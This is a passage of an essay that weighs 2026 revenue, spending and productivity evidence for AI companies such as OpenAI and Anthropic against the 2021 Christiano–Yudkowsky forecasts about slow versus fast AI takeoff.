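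Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile post that relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributes the difference to partners' gross revenue. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes $30 on to the developer, gross revenue is $100 and the developer's own revenue is $30. Both are legitimate measures, but the developer can use only the $30 to pay its bills.

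OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The *Journal*'s sources blamed a cool reception for GPT-6.2. Freedom Bunker also cites data from OpenRouter, a service businesses use to buy access to many models. OpenAI's share of spending there, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s within about two months.

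OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so these swings are probably larger than in the market as a whole. But where customers can switch this easily, the developer of Christiano's half-price predecessor might lose its advantage in weeks, rather than make the six months of absurd profits he described.

Even free users have started to bring in some money. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and according to Freedom Bunker, the ads now earn $3 billion a year, or roughly $3 for each user who doesn't pay.

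### Why the revenue is not yet a return

OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) notes that the *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion. The lower figure matches the adjusted margin that OpenAI gave investors, so the higher one may include costs that the adjustment excludes. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report from unnamed people that OpenAI will burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion as it expects.

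Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) explains that the company had spent $5 billion on computing capacity under short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts, and recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

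Anthropic's filing reports a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, but about $94 billion of that is an accounting charge, so the loss is weak evidence of whether customers find Claude valuable. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

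Operating results are also a poor guide to whether any one system has paid for itself, because a developer sells one model while building the next. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving a profit of $1 billion after training costs. But if the company spends $5 billion that year on training a successor, its accounts show a loss of $3 billion. The company's investors then have to wait to see whether the successor sells, even though the first model was a good investment. Christiano's financing argument concerns single models, and neither company publishes accounts for those.

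A return also has to cover money that companies have promised but not yet spent. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $448 billion of that falls due before December 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, while its current revenue is $68 billion a year. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September. If its growth stops, Anthropic can therefore still pay next year's bills, but not the later ones.

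Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the large cloud companies Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion. If everything they bought lasted five years, they would need to earn $145 billion a year to recover 2026's spending alone, before paying for electricity or making a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. The comparison is rough, since the cloud companies have many other customers, use some of the equipment for their own products, and own buildings that will last much longer than five years. But it suggests the cloud companies are building for much more demand than the two laboratories can pay for today.

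Investors expect this demand to arrive. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. It raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of these companies make chips or sell computing, so some of their money is likely to come back to them as sales. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of AI's value than the same sum from customers would be.

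### Profits and productivity outside the laboratories

Customers report less effect on their profits than their spending on AI would suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent over that year.

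AI can create value that doesn't show up in profit. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by 20 percent and competition forces them all to cut their fees by the same amount, their clients benefit but no firm reports a higher profit. A company that is still reorganizing might also report no gain yet, as the J-curve predicts. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from the simplest one, that the tools haven't helped much. It also relies on managers' opinions of what caused a change in profit, and few companies have tested this with an experiment.

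"Valuable" could also mean visible in national output, but a rough calculation suggests that any effect would be hard to see. Suppose the 22 percent of American firms that use AI produce 22 percent of output, that AI helps with a fifth of their working hours, and that it raises productivity in those hours by 15 percent, as in the customer-support study. National productivity would then rise by about 0.7 percent, or a little over 0.2 percentage points a year if the gain were spread over three years. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

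If economic growth speeds up, economists still have to work out which part of the AI boom caused it. Building a data center adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone makes good use of its computers. Faster growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive. If growth stays normal, AI may still be helping users of free services, whose benefits national accounts barely count.

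### Work that AI does for its own developers

AI companies also benefit from using their own systems, a return that doesn't appear as sales. In its prospectus, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. It had earlier reported over 80 percent for May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

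These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models as raters for the last one. The share of code is also a poor measure of the value of AI's help, since the GitHub study found far larger gains in code written than in software released. METR's reviewers credited AI with speeding up Anthropic's progress but found that researchers still used it mainly as an assistant. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

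Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, but the increase would probably have been large even if nobody at the company had used Claude. A software company can sell to many more customers without hiring many more people, and Anthropic was also spending far more on computing for each employee.

Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity is stronger evidence. The company says that customers want more than it can supply, so an hour of computing spent on Claude's work inside the company is often an hour it could have sold. Anthropic evidently considers that work worth at least as much as the lost sale, though it could be wrong.

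Anthropic also seems to expect most of the benefit later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is meant to attract investors as well as warn them, so the plan isn't evidence that Anthropic will succeed. But it does mean that current sales may understate how valuable partial systems are to the companies that have them.

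### Scoring the 2021 forecasts

In 2021 Christiano called Codex "still not useful" but expected coding assistants to improve gradually. That forecast has been broadly right. Coding tools are now a large part of why Anthropic's sales have overtaken OpenAI's, though people still dispute how much these tools speed up finished work.

His numbers were far too low. Even at the top of his range, $10 million in 2021 and doubling every year, Codex would be worth $320 million in 2026. If coding accounted for only a tenth of Anthropic's current revenue, it would bring in $6.8 billion a year, about 21 times as much.

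Partial systems earned more than Christiano had predicted, and earned it earlier, so the error in his forecast supports his larger argument. Yudkowsky had said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" against that forecast, and he would have won on those terms. Christiano had turned down a bet in that form and said it would have to be on whether the value was over or under some figure. Yudkowsky had made no forecast of his own for Codex.

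They also discussed betting on whether income from Codex would grow smoothly or in jumps, but never agreed on what would count as a jump. The evidence since then could support either view. Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.4-fold in one quarter and 1.5-fold in the next, and OpenAI's grew by half in a quarter and then stopped growing for two months. But neither company went from nothing to its present size in one step.

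The companies' finances fit another of Christiano's expectations. He said he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth much more than the amount spent, at least in a competitive field. OpenAI spends more than twice what it takes in, and Anthropic spends about as much as it takes in, as one would expect if no developer had found a cheap way to build an enormously valuable product.

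Christiano's most ambitious forecast was that the world would invest trillions of dollars in AI before takeoff, largely in hope of future profit, with yearly revenue also "probably in the trillions." Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano estimated that the world spent around $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research in 2021.

| Part of the forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
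|---|---|
| Trillions in investment | Close: four cloud companies planned $725 billion for 2026 alone, and Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion |
| Trillions in yearly revenue | Not close: OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion |
| Rising value in many industries | Partly true: many large companies buy AI, but few can show a profit from it |
| World output growing much faster before takeoff | No sign yet |

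The investment counts against Yudkowsky, because AI spending has grown much larger than his general picture of a sclerotic economy would suggest. He had said that it could grow rapidly only if AI could make huge profits without regulators effectively prohibiting them. Bitcoin was an exception of this kind, and coding assistants are a similar one. He had named them himself as a lightly regulated product whose income might take a big leap.

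He also said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, and ChatGPT alone already has more weekly users than that, nine years before 2035. But someone who types a few questions a week uses AI less than most office workers used computers in 2005, so it is debatable whether AI already has as large a role in the economy as computers had then.

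Revenue is less decisive evidence. Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year "pretty seamlessly", just by redirecting the technology industry's existing research spending. Current revenue is below that level, so by his account it is too low to show that AI is changing the rest of the economy. He also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in one year. Spending has risen steeply, but not by that much in a single year.

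Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AI suddenly ended the world, while Christiano expected growth to speed up at some point before the most powerful systems arrived. Growth in 2026 is ordinary, as both would predict if those systems are still some years away.

### Does income from language models count for Christiano?

By 2023, language models were earning roughly $1 billion a year, and Christiano argued that this was already evidence for his side. He reasoned that revenue was almost certain to rise rapidly if large neural networks were going to transform the economy, and had perhaps a 25 percent chance of doing so if they weren't. Seeing revenue rise rapidly should therefore multiply the odds of transformation by about four, which would move someone from 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3) to 57 percent (odds of 4 to 3). Christiano said he had moved from 25 to 50 percent.

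A critic who expected AGI to need a different design answered that everybody had always expected AI to earn a billion dollars. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad translation software since the 1990s. The controversial prediction was that AI weaker than AGI would reach something like $100 trillion a year. In the critic's view, such AI could become as important as cars or the internet but no more important, leaving the real transformation to AGI.

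The critic is right that success at an easy prediction shouldn't earn much credit for a hard one. But Christiano asked where the ceiling on AI revenue was supposed to be, and why AI could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. Revenue has since passed $100 billion. If a skeptic had thought the ceiling equally likely to fall in each tenfold step from $1 billion to $10 trillion, that eliminates two of the four steps. But the critic refused to let Christiano attribute such an even spread to him, and the revenue doesn't count against a skeptic who had put the ceiling at several trillion dollars.

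Christiano accepted that the dispute wouldn't formally end until AI was worth about $100 trillion a year, though he thought a fast takeoff would look much less feasible at $10 trillion. AI revenue today is about 1% of the lower figure. Users may get far more from AI than they pay for it, but its value to them would have to be about 100 times revenue to reach $10 trillion, which would be extraordinary.

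The two also disagreed about how language models relate to AGI. If AGI will come from a different technology, the income from language models is weak evidence of how that technology will arrive. Christiano replied that if other systems transform the world first, takeoff has been slow whatever people call AGI, and AGI then matters much less. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts a fast takeoff, but it doesn't help predict whether language models will transform the world.

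### Whether the growth test has come any closer

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year. For a $100 trillion economy, that means about $19 trillion of additional output in the first year, or about 175 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that revenue tripled every year, it would take between four and five years to reach $19 trillion.

However, growth doesn't have to be even. Output would also double in four years if it grew by 3, 10, 25 and 45 percent in successive years, and the first of those years would look ordinary. A slow takeoff could therefore have begun in 2026 without showing up in the growth figures.

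By this test, anyone who expects world output to start doubling every year by the end of 2030 must also think either that the four-year doubling is starting about now or that takeoff will be fast. They face this choice despite the commercial success of partial systems.

Some argue that takeoff has already begun, because current systems speed up programming and mathematics and do things that most people once thought would require AGI. Others reply that the economy still looks much as it did in 2018. If the steep part of takeoff has started while world output grows at its usual 3 percent, this takeoff is much closer to the kind Christiano argued against.
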